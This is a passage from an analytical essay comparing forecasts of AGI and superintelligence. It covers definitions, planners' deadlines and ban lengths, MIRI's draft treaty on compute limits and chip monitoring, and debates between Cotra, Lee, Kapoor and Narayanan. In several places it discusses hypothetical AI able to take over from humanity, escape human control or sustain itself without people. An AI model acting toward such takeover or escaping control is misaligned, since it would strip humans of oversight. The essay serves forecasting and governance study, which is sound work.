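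Ball and Cotra were both applying OpenAI's definition. Ball's reading is easier to accept for anyone who divides work into separate tasks, because the model could do a great many of them, while people who think of whole jobs held for months will tend to agree with Cotra. Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the same model.

| Definition | Did Claude Opus 4.5 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Yes, since much weaker models did in 2023 |
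| Competent AGI | Unclear, because there is no agreed benchmark |
| Exceptional AGI | Almost certainly not, since this level includes learning new skills |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes according to Ball, no according to Cotra |
| Scored definition | No official score; at most 90% without long-term memory storage |
| Hassabis's definition | No, since he still placed AGI in the future in July 2026 |

Later evidence has weakened Cotra's example but has not settled the argument. Leading models now make money in a simulated vending business, although far less than a good human player would.

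### Milestones that nobody can see AI pass

Rejecting a claim of AGI is easier than confirming one. Morris and colleagues note that a critic needs only to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A supporter needs an agreed list of tasks and pass mark, and neither exists. More concrete milestones only partly solve this problem. Cotra prefers to forecast AI that could sustain itself without humans, but expects a period when nobody is sure whether such AI exists.

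The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud, which is a useful landmark from a distance but much less useful up close. He prefers to forecast the point at which AI can cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress.

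A critic objected that these milestones are just as hard to observe. People could argue for years over whether AI "could" take over, as they have over AGI, and it would be hard to tell permanent unemployability from ordinary unemployment. The three events might also happen at quite different times.

Ord accepted that his milestones were vague and could be reached at different times, but he defended them as a guide to planning. He wants to know how long people have to influence the outcome, for instance by solving alignment or pausing AI development. A more verifiable milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how its date relates to the end of that period. Its date would also depend on the last few jobs, some of which might stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

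This is a good defence of using vague milestones in one person's plans, but it doesn't make them suitable for comparing forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to be capable of a takeover in 2029 and to have made half of all people unemployable by 2034. A planner who wants to be ready for either event can work towards 2029 without deciding which one defines the milestone. But if one forecaster reports 2029 and the other reports 2034, they will seem to disagree by five years even though they agree on both dates.

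Google DeepMind's safety plan can work with a vague milestone for much the same reason. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's general abilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, so the company could test its safety measures as models improve, without needing to identify the day a model reached Level 4. But they also find it plausible that automated research will set off runaway acceleration. In that case, progress could be smooth relative to research effort and still leave the company very little time to notice a problem.

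### Records for three dates

| Record | Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Khoja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Powerful AI systems, understood as Exceptional AGI; slightly below TED-AI | AGI with all the brain's cognitive capabilities, at no stated level of skill | A public model scoring above 95% on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Date | By 2030 | Mid-2028 to mid-2031, if "a few" means two to five years | End of 2028 |
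| Strength of the claim | Plausible, with no probability | Probable, with no number | Median; 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Condition | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Said when, and by whom | April 2025, by the company's researchers | 14 July 2026, by its chief executive | 22 October 2025, by one co-author of the definition |

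## A Narrow Path, Keep the Future Human and MIRI: deadlines and bans in place of forecasts

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic give dates for AI they are trying to build. Groups that want to stop some of that AI tend to publish other numbers, such as a year by which governments must act or the length of a ban. These numbers are not forecasts, though they are easy to mistake for them. A campaigner who wants governments to ban superintelligence by 2028 does not necessarily expect it in about 2028, and one who wants a 20-year ban does not necessarily think it is 20 years away.

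Three plans illustrate the problem. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025.

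### What each plan wants to stop

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, described superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. ControlAI's follow-up, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, defines it only as "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined". This standard is much higher, because an AI could beat any one person at every task and still achieve less than billions of people working together. ControlAI also wants to ban precursors such as automated AI research, so its restrictions would apply well before AI met either definition.

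In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ enormously and AI is already far above them at some tasks and below them at others. A program that plays Go better than anyone lacks generality, for example, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks autonomy. "Full" AGI has all three properties, performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills. Aguirre notes that no single person could do this, though a large group of top experts working together could.

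Full AGI is therefore close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Aguirre wants to stop both full AGI and superintelligence, while allowing "Tool AI" that does not combine high levels of all three properties. He also defines weaker grades of AGI, the weakest of which performs at an average human level; his examples include Claude 3.5, a 2024 model. Anyone who quotes him on "AGI" therefore has to specify the grade.

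*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft agreement, defines superintelligence in two ways. It first describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The articles of the agreement then define it as any AI so far above humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An AI might meet the second definition before the first if it were far better than people at biology and hacking but no better at writing novels. The second definition also depends on the state of the world, because better defences against pandemics could disqualify a system that would have met it a year earlier. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon defined superintelligence as AI better than any human at every cognitive task and "likely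 every human combined", and said he didn't think there was one standard definition.

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and treats unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to decide whether an AI was superintelligent. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has already taken about four times that much. Scher and colleagues write that they chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so the limit is not an estimate of where superintelligence begins.

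### The forecasts in the plans

*A Narrow Path* has the most explicit forecast of the three. The podcast's host cited its estimate of 3 to 15 years, or 2027 to 2039 counting from 2024. He applied it loosely to "something like AGI" or more advanced systems, while Miotti's answer was about superintelligence. Neither gave a probability, so Miotti could consider the range 50% likely to be right, or 95%.

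Miotti based the early end on estimates from people in the field, including a recent blog post by Altman, which he read as putting superintelligence roughly three or more years away. If the post was *The Intelligence Age*, three years is well short of Altman's "few thousand days". The late end allows for a slowdown in the gains from larger models while better algorithms continue to bring progress. Miotti also said he didn't think the exact timeframe mattered much.

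Aguirre is more emphatic, calling AI that matches and then exceeds the full range of human abilities "imminent". He thinks the vast majority of experts can no longer defend the idea that it is decades away. He takes his probabilities from forecasters who, he says, have good records and gave AGI "by some definition" a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. He refers readers to two Metaculus questions, one about "weak" AGI and the other about "full" AGI. If the later end of each range belongs to the full version, these forecasters gave it a 25% chance by March 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2030. Aguirre thought weak AGI by his own definition already existed, so the forecasters' version must be harder to reach.

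In a table of abilities that AI still lacked, Aguirre estimates how likely different methods are to bring AI to human level. For planning, one of those abilities, he gives a 10% chance that scaling up current methods will be enough, an 85% chance that those methods will have to be combined with other known techniques, and a 5% chance that new techniques will be needed. These percentages don't cover timing, so someone could accept them and expect human-level planning in either 2027 or 2045.

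Scher and colleagues write that it is hard to predict when AI companies will succeed. The closest they come to a forecast is saying that if recent progress continues for another few years, it "might well" take AI well beyond human level in all or nearly all domains. They also cite independent experts whose median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2033, but those forecasts were for the automation of AI research. The "10%" that recurs in the paper is a chance of human extinction, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

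### What a deadline reveals

A planner can derive a deadline for action from a forecast only after choosing what probability of being too late to accept.

Let F(t) be the probability a planner assigns to the milestone arriving by date t. If a ban takes effect on date D and works perfectly afterwards, the chance that the milestone arrives before the ban is F(D). A planner who will accept a chance of at most r needs F(D) ≤ r, so the latest acceptable deadline is the date when F(t) reaches r.

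Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033. Her deadline for a ban is 2028 if she accepts a 10% risk that it comes too late, and 2033, her median, if she accepts a 50% risk. Few people who fear extinction would accept a 50% risk, so the deadlines in their plans should come from the early part of their forecasts. A newspaper that reported 2028 as the year she expects superintelligence would misstate her forecast, because she thinks there is a 90% chance it won't have arrived by then.

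Two planners can share a deadline and disagree completely about when superintelligence will probably arrive.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2028 | 2028 |
| Median date | 2031 | 2055 |
| Accepted risk of being too late | 10% | 10% |
| Deadline | 2028 | 2028 |

Planner A thinks superintelligence is close. Planner B thinks it is probably a generation away but can't rule out the next few years. They would support the same law at the same time, even though their median forecasts are 24 years apart.

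The accepted risk depends partly on how dangerous the planner thinks the milestone is. Suppose two people share the forecast above and both tolerate a 1% chance of extinction. One thinks superintelligence built without a ban would cause extinction 10% of the time, so he can accept a 10% chance that it arrives before the ban, which makes his deadline 2028. The other thinks it would cause extinction 90% of the time, so she can accept only about a 1.1% chance and needs the ban well before 2028. Someone who compared only their deadlines would wrongly conclude that she expects superintelligence sooner.

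This matters for MIRI, which cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose thesis is that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI also points out that the nuclear industry and others guard against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%, or below 0.1%. Someone who accepts both the thesis and that safety standard would tolerate less than a 0.1% chance of superintelligence arriving first. If a forecast includes superintelligence as a serious possibility, the chance of its arrival almost always passes 0.1% within a short time, so the deadline is close to today whether the median is 2028 or 2058.

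Even when the accepted risk is known, a deadline gives only an upper limit on the probability the planner assigns to the milestone arriving by then. Planners can choose an earlier date than their forecasts require, perhaps because a summit or an election offers a good opportunity. A planner who accepts a 10% risk and sets a 2028 deadline gives the milestone at most a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and could give it only 2%.

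The relevant milestone may also come before the one in the plan's title. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because such a system could find more efficient algorithms that undermine limits on computing power. Their framework restricts training, but once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its use. A deadline based on this reasoning reflects an early percentile of the planner's forecast for automated research. The planner would normally assign an even lower probability to superintelligence by that date.

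### Time to put a policy in place

A ban has to be working by the deadline, so the latest date governments can start on it is the deadline minus the lead time, which is the number of years the policy takes to put in place. Lead times for treaties can be long. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. The table applies that nine-year lead time, and a shorter one of four years, to the forecaster with a 10% date of 2028 and a median of 2033.

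| Accepted risk | Deadline | Latest start, 4-year lead | Latest start, 9-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2024 | 2019 |
| 50% | 2033 | 2029 | 2024 |

Three of the four starting dates have already passed. A forecaster whose median is seven years away can therefore still call for starting immediately if the lead time is long enough. Someone who sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2035 would reach the same conclusion with a nine-year lead time.

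Short timelines leave even less time for a treaty. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed in June 2026 that he expected full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years, or around mid-2028 to mid-2029. At START's pace, talks would have had to begin in 2019 or 2020 for a treaty to be in force by then. Governments might move much faster in an emergency, and Scher and colleagues think leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. Miotti is less confident about speed and considers even five to ten years a challenging deadline for governments, so the early end of his own forecast would leave them too little time.

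Delay also makes MIRI's agreement harder to enforce, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. The agreement relies on inspectors finding and monitoring large groups of AI chips. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft requires monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. After three years at that rate, the equivalent limit would be about 0.6 of one H100, and inspectors would have to track individual chips. The draft bans some AI research partly to stop these algorithmic improvements. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could still want the agreement soon, while it is possible to enforce.

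MIRI does not estimate how long its proposed agreement would take to put in place. It describes six possible stages, from a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders to the safe development of superintelligence, but gives no dates for them.

### How long a ban lasts

The three plans also differ in how long they would keep the restrictions.

| Plan | Length of the ban | What would end it |
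|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | Defences and a science of intelligence good enough to keep AI under control |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No number of years | Enough scientific understanding and governance to proceed safely |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Unlimited, "potentially decades" | A proven field of alignment research and controls on misuse, among other conditions |

When the podcast's host asked Miotti why he had chosen 20 years rather than 5 or 50, he called the number a "forcing function", meaning that the planners have to check whether their measures together would really prevent superintelligence for that long. He also thought that governments would need much of that time to build institutions and scientists would need it to lay the foundations for safe AI. Some people he knew considered 20 years too short. His answer did not depend on when superintelligence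 would otherwise arrive.

Scher and colleagues likewise justify a long halt by the difficulty of alignment. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough to solve alignment. They also want time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power, which could remain problems even if alignment proved easy. "Unlimited duration" is ordinary treaty language and doesn't guarantee permanence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had no end date, and the United States left it in 2019.

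A planner who thinks the safety work will take 20 years needs a 20-year ban, whether superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 or 2050. Another planner might expect it in 2028 but want only a two-year ban, because she thinks researchers have nearly solved alignment. The length of a ban therefore shows how much safety work its author thinks remains, but not the author's median forecast for superintelligence. At most, it shows that the author thinks superintelligence is possible during those years, since a ban would otherwise be pointless.

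A twenty-year ban starting in 2024 would end in 2044, later than ControlAI's entire range for superintelligence. That end date isn't a forecast, and it isn't a target date for superintelligence, unlike 2040 in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, because the last phase of *A Narrow Path* aims for powerful AI tools under human control and leaves superintelligence out.

A short ban can also reflect opposite expectations about safety research. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who weighs the risk of superintelligence against the lives it might extend. He favours launching soon if safety research is progressing very fast, because the risk will fall quickly anyway, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He thinks a longer delay is justified only at rates in between. Someone who accepts his reasoning and proposes a one-year pause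 could therefore be very optimistic or very pessimistic about safety research.

### Plans that would be the same for any date

Miotti told the podcast that the world would be in real trouble if superintelligence came in 3 years, and also if it came in 15, unless people planned ahead. He recommends the same thing in both cases. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, a speaker compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver should brake because she can't see how far away the edge is, so the argument only applies when the distance can't be forecast.

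A plan that someone would be equally likely to propose with a short or a long forecast isn't evidence that they hold the short one. If Miotti would recommend the same ban whether his median was 2028 or 2038, readers can't infer his median from the recommendation. Nor can they infer a forecast from the "anytime" approach that Shah and colleagues chose for Google DeepMind.

Suppose a journalist finds ten organisations that want immediate restrictions on superintelligence. Three have published a median arrival date earlier than 2030, and the other seven have published none. The journalist would be wrong to report that ten organisations expect superintelligence before 2030. All three with published medians do, but the views of the other seven are unknown, and several of them might be like Planner B.

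Drafting a treaty against superintelligence is only weak evidence that the drafters expect it soon. They probably do expect it earlier than the average person does, since people rarely spend months on a treaty against something they consider remote. But a 10% chance within a few years would be reason enough to write one. Explicit statements are better evidence where they exist. Aguirre's "imminent" agrees with short forecasts, regardless of his views on restricting AI.

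Conditional statements and repeated demands are not forecasts. ControlAI warns that humanity risks losing control of its future "if" companies create superintelligence in the next few years, but it could say this and still think they probably won't. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, was still calling for a ban in June 2026, but that alone doesn't show whether his range had changed.

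These plans also provide little independent support for the forecasts they cite. Miotti drew partly on Altman, Aguirre on Metaculus, and MIRI on a paper by Lifland and colleagues. Counting both the original forecasts and the plans that repeat them would count some of the same opinions twice.

### Records for the three plans

A blank cell means that the plan's authors gave nothing to put there. None of the three plans includes its authors' own median date.

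| Record | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Superintelligence, in many cases smarter than all humans combined | Full AGI; roughly TED-AI | AI well beyond human level in all or nearly all domains; between TED-AI and superintelligence |
| Date | 2027 to 2039 | | Late 2027 to late 2030, if "another few years" means two to five |
| Strength of the claim | An estimate, with no probability | "Imminent", with no probability | Possible |
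| Condition | | AI development continues on its present course | Progress continues as in the previous five years |
| Said when, and by whom | 2024, by ControlAI | 5 March 2025, by Aguirre | November 2025, by four authors at MIRI |

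## Opponents who agreed on a definition before comparing dates

Most of the people behind these plans predict a date for an event they defined themselves, so a critic can dismiss the date by disputing the definition. In two exchanges, opponents agreed on the event before comparing dates. One group agreed on a meaning for "strong AGI", and two writers debated when AI would be able to survive without humans. In both exchanges, their predicted dates were still decades apart.

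### Strong AGI, or "humans in the cloud"

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy gradually, over decades. In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none, and instead wrote up the views they shared.

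The resulting statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), defines strong AGI as AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. This definition is close to that of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The three forecasters from *AI 2027* had median dates for strong AGI of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians match those they gave for TED-AI in their January 2026 forecasts.

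Both sides accepted several dated expectations.

| Shared expectation | Date |
|---|---|
| AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Before 2029 |
| The world will look basically as it did in 2025, and AI will not independently discover new science | Early 2029 |
| AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 |

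They also agreed on four points that don't depend on when strong AGI arrives: alignment is unsolved, AI must not control critical systems, developers should be more open, and governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

Two of the dated expectations lasted about a year or less. The expectation about discovery has already failed, at least if mathematics counts as science, because an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project's forecasters only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They now give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Even a forecaster at 35% would need to add only 15 percentage points for 2028 to reach even odds of arrival before 2029.

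Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree about what would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon. Suppose one side gives it a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other gives it 2%, and both think it would upend the world soon afterwards in 90% of cases. They would then put the chance of an upheaval at 54% and 1.8%, and the whole difference would come from their estimates of whether strong AGI will arrive by 2035.

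Kapoor and Narayanan gave no median date for strong AGI, but said they do not expect it "anytime soon". In the joint statement, they also said they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans would leave few such jobs, so they presumably expect strong AGI after 2075, which is 40 to 45 years later than the other side's medians.

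The agreed definition also leaves open how strong AGI would be developed. Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, so they think no company could build it in a laboratory by making models larger. They think it would have to develop through use in the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect it to come from automated research inside AI companies.

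### The case against AGI as a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no capability threshold deserves this much attention. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect.

Their main reason is diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads through an economy. A new model ability changes little until companies build products around it, workers learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of factories that replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else. This did not work well, and owners took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

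Narayanan sees the same obstacle in software engineering, where he estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer would do only 1.5 times as much work, because deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result would still take as long as before. Unreliability also slows adoption. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely hand those over, but if its 30% of failures might fall on any task, someone has to check them all. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose dramatically in models released over about two years, while reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

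Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both, since proving theorems is a capability but ordering materials and directing experiments require permission. OpenAI's definition of AGI also depends on permission, since an AI system can't outperform medical researchers at their jobs if society forbids it to run large trials on people. Because a system's effects depend on what people allow, Kapoor and Narayanan think people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

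This is a good objection to definitions based on the whole economy. It has less force against the Automated Coder or AI research parity, because the company that develops the AI is also the one that has to adopt it.

### Automated research before diffusion

The AI Futures Project built its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in the summer of 2025, on that exception. The group points out that AI companies face little regulation, are skilled with AI and already use their latest models, so slow adoption in hospitals and courts would not stop them from automating their own research. If that research produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to overcome barriers elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group expected a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years, or between 2027 and 2035.

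Cotra made a related argument to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), where the two were asking different questions. The date by which AI has taken over every job depends on the most cautious users, but Cotra wants to know where the first explosive consequences could appear. Regulation and customers' preferences hold back helpful uses more than criminal ones. Cotra fears that companies will use AI almost entirely for more AI research, so that outsiders see little change for a few years and then a great deal at once.

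Narayanan said that much of the learning has to happen through deployment, and that the effects on everyone else will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. Cotra then asked him to imagine AI companies rapidly deferring to their systems across very broad domains, with AI working at the level of a team leader and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

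METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, suggests that automated research can matter well before most of the economy has adapted. But people at OpenAI were still setting priorities and judging results in August 2026, so the company had not clearly reached the level of deference that Cotra described.

In July 2026 Narayanan still considered his framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement produces a break with the past. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress, and thinks none of them implies another. For example, faster research in a data centre would not by itself cure cancer, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Even so, he and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI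 as normal technology* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The need for clinical trials is better evidence that AI's benefits will arrive slowly than that its harms will. A system outside human control would not need a regulator's approval or a cautious customer to do damage. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people can withhold the power AI would need to do this, and that business incentives and regulation will encourage them to. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and the history of electricity is little help in judging it. For someone planning against loss of control, the date when research is automated matters more than the date by which most firms have reorganised.

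### AI that could survive without humans

Cotra's preferred milestone, self-sufficient AI, requires some adoption as well as ability. In Planned Obsolescence, she defined it as a population of AI systems, together with its chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. An AI that could run power stations might still fail this test if people had never let it run any. Cotra likes that the test depends on adoption, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. In terms of her six milestones, self-sufficiency is roughly adequacy in AI production.

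*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. They accept the same definition of self-sufficient AI, but their estimates of when it will arrive are about 40 years apart. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, has a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

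Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots work well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, though he knows of no major breakthrough they lacked. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations about a decade ago, but the rest took much longer than people expected. He thinks humanoid robots need far better hands, and bodies that run for years without expensive repairs. Until then, it will usually make more sense to use a cheap specialised robot and have a person do the last 1% of the job.

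Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing robots useful. She expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel. She also allows that superintelligent systems could do without humanoid robots by directing people and machines to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves.

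The gap is partly due to the number of robots required. Suppose factories make 10,000 usable humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra mentions, and double their output every year. If none wear out, there will be about 10 million after 10 years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which is compatible with her date, but Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion, which would take until after it. He also denies that today's models are good enough for the doubling to start this year.

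They also disagree about how easily AI could learn what workers know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know isn't in textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on those tasks, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

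Their disagreement about AI's mental abilities may be much smaller than 40 years. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary cognitive capabilities existed within 10 years. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. That puts his median for this weaker milestone at 2066 or earlier. He believes running a society this way would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggested thousands might be enough.

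Both would revise their dates if humanoid robots improved or spread faster or slower than they expected. Cotra also wants researchers to count how many people the AI population depends on. She guesses the number is now tens of millions. A falling count would show progress without anyone having to decide whether AI had crossed a threshold.

### Dates for economic effects

Kapoor and Narayanan decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview. They are more willing to date AI's effects. Narayanan expects society to have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now", or by about 2046. He also agrees that AGI is "already here" in the sense that gradual adoption of existing models would be enough to transform the economy. On that reading, he dates AGI earlier than Kokotajlo does, so his date for AGI reveals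 little about his view.

Both sides could make forecasts about economic growth. Cotra said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that defining transformative AI by its impact helps to isolate what people care about, whatever the program looks like inside. Kapoor and Narayanan regard a change in the growth rate as a good proxy for fundamental economic change, and discuss growth of 10% a year as an example. Each side could give a median forecast for the first year in which the world economy grows by 10%, and a probability that it never does. The share of working hours in which people use AI would show smaller changes. One estimate for the United States in August 2024 was between 0.5% and 3.5%, and forecasters could say when they expect the share to pass 25%.

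Effects are easier to observe than capabilities but probably harder to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 was eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social impact, as he has acknowledged. A date for growth may also come too late for anyone worried about events inside AI companies. Toner (2026) recommends naming the milestone, such as fully automated AI research, that one expects to trigger a major change, and explaining why. A useful comparison between these camps would need each camp's dates for that milestone and for growth, since much of their disagreement is about the time between the two.

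### Records for each side

The 2075 date follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast about jobs; they have not stated it themselves.

| Record | *AI 2027* forecasters | Kapoor and Narayanan | Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Strong AGI; roughly TED-AI | Strong AGI; roughly TED-AI | Fundamental reorganisation of work around AI |
| Date | 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen), 2035 (Lifland) | After 2075 | About 2046 |
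| Strength of the claim | Medians | Expected, with no probability | Expected, with no probability |
| Condition | Not clear whether they allowed for a slowdown | None stated | No discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement |
| Said when, and by whom | 12 November 2025, by three forecasters | 12 November 2025, by both | 9 July 2026, by one person |

| Record | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
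| Event | Self-sufficient AI; roughly adequacy in AI production | The same |
| Date | Early 2036 | About 2076 |
| Strength of the claim | More likely than not; possible by early 2031 | Median; under 10% by about 2046, and 10–20% never |
| Condition | None stated | None stated |
| Said when, and by whom | January 2026, by one person, who gave the same ten years in the conversation with Lee | 2026, by one person |

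## How far a date moves when only the milestone changes

Cotra and Lee accepted the same definition but gave dates about 40 years apart. Other comparisons keep the same forecasters and change the milestone, so we can estimate how much the milestone affects the date. The largest such differences come from surveys, and they are also the hardest to interpret.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

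In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined answers to one question gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The answers to another gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to fully automate every human occupation by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. The AI Futures Project has cited 2047 and 2116 as the survey's two medians for AGI, "depending on the definition".

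Respondents put full automation 69 years after the first milestone, a gap the definitions can't explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them, so full automation should become possible no later than the first milestone.

If the questions are read literally, the whole 69-year gap comes from their wording. People may picture something short and well specified when they read "task", and the job they find hardest to imagine a machine doing when they read "every occupation". Some respondents may also have thought about laws and customers despite the instructions, in which case part of the gap reflects a belief, like Narayanan's, that adoption will be slow. It isn't possible to tell from the answers how many did so.

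The wording of the question also changed the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others by what year it would reach a given probability. Someone with a settled forecast would answer both consistently, since the answers describe the same probability curve. The AI Futures Project calls the difference between the two groups huge, and takes it as a sign that most of these experts had not thought much about when AGI would arrive.

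The survey is more useful for showing which way forecasts are moving. Its two medians moved earlier by 13 and 48 years in a single year, from 2060 to 2047 and from 2164 to 2116. All of these answers predate the models of 2025 and 2026. When the AI Futures Project reviewed the evidence in December 2025, an aggregate of forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

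The two Metaculus questions that Aguirre cites describe different events, since "full" AGI requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. If the two ends of his two-to-five-year range come from the "weak" and "full" questions, the stricter definition adds three years, presumably mostly because it is harder to meet.

### Does a new definition double or triple a median?

Individual forecasters who date several milestones are a better test than surveys, because they know what they said about the other milestones. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that for someone whose timelines are a few years long, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple" the median forecast, a claim that can be checked against her own dates.

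In the spring of 2026 she expected AI research adequacy, the point at which AI could just barely keep research going alone, within a couple of years. She expected research parity a couple of years later, with a median of early 2030. Because parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands, she allowed only another year for research supremacy, the point at which removing people would speed up research. The resulting AI would need far less data to learn new skills, including those used in robotics, mining and chip manufacture. After that, automating the production of AI would mostly require building enough machines and deploying AI in enough places. Her median for production parity was mid-2032.

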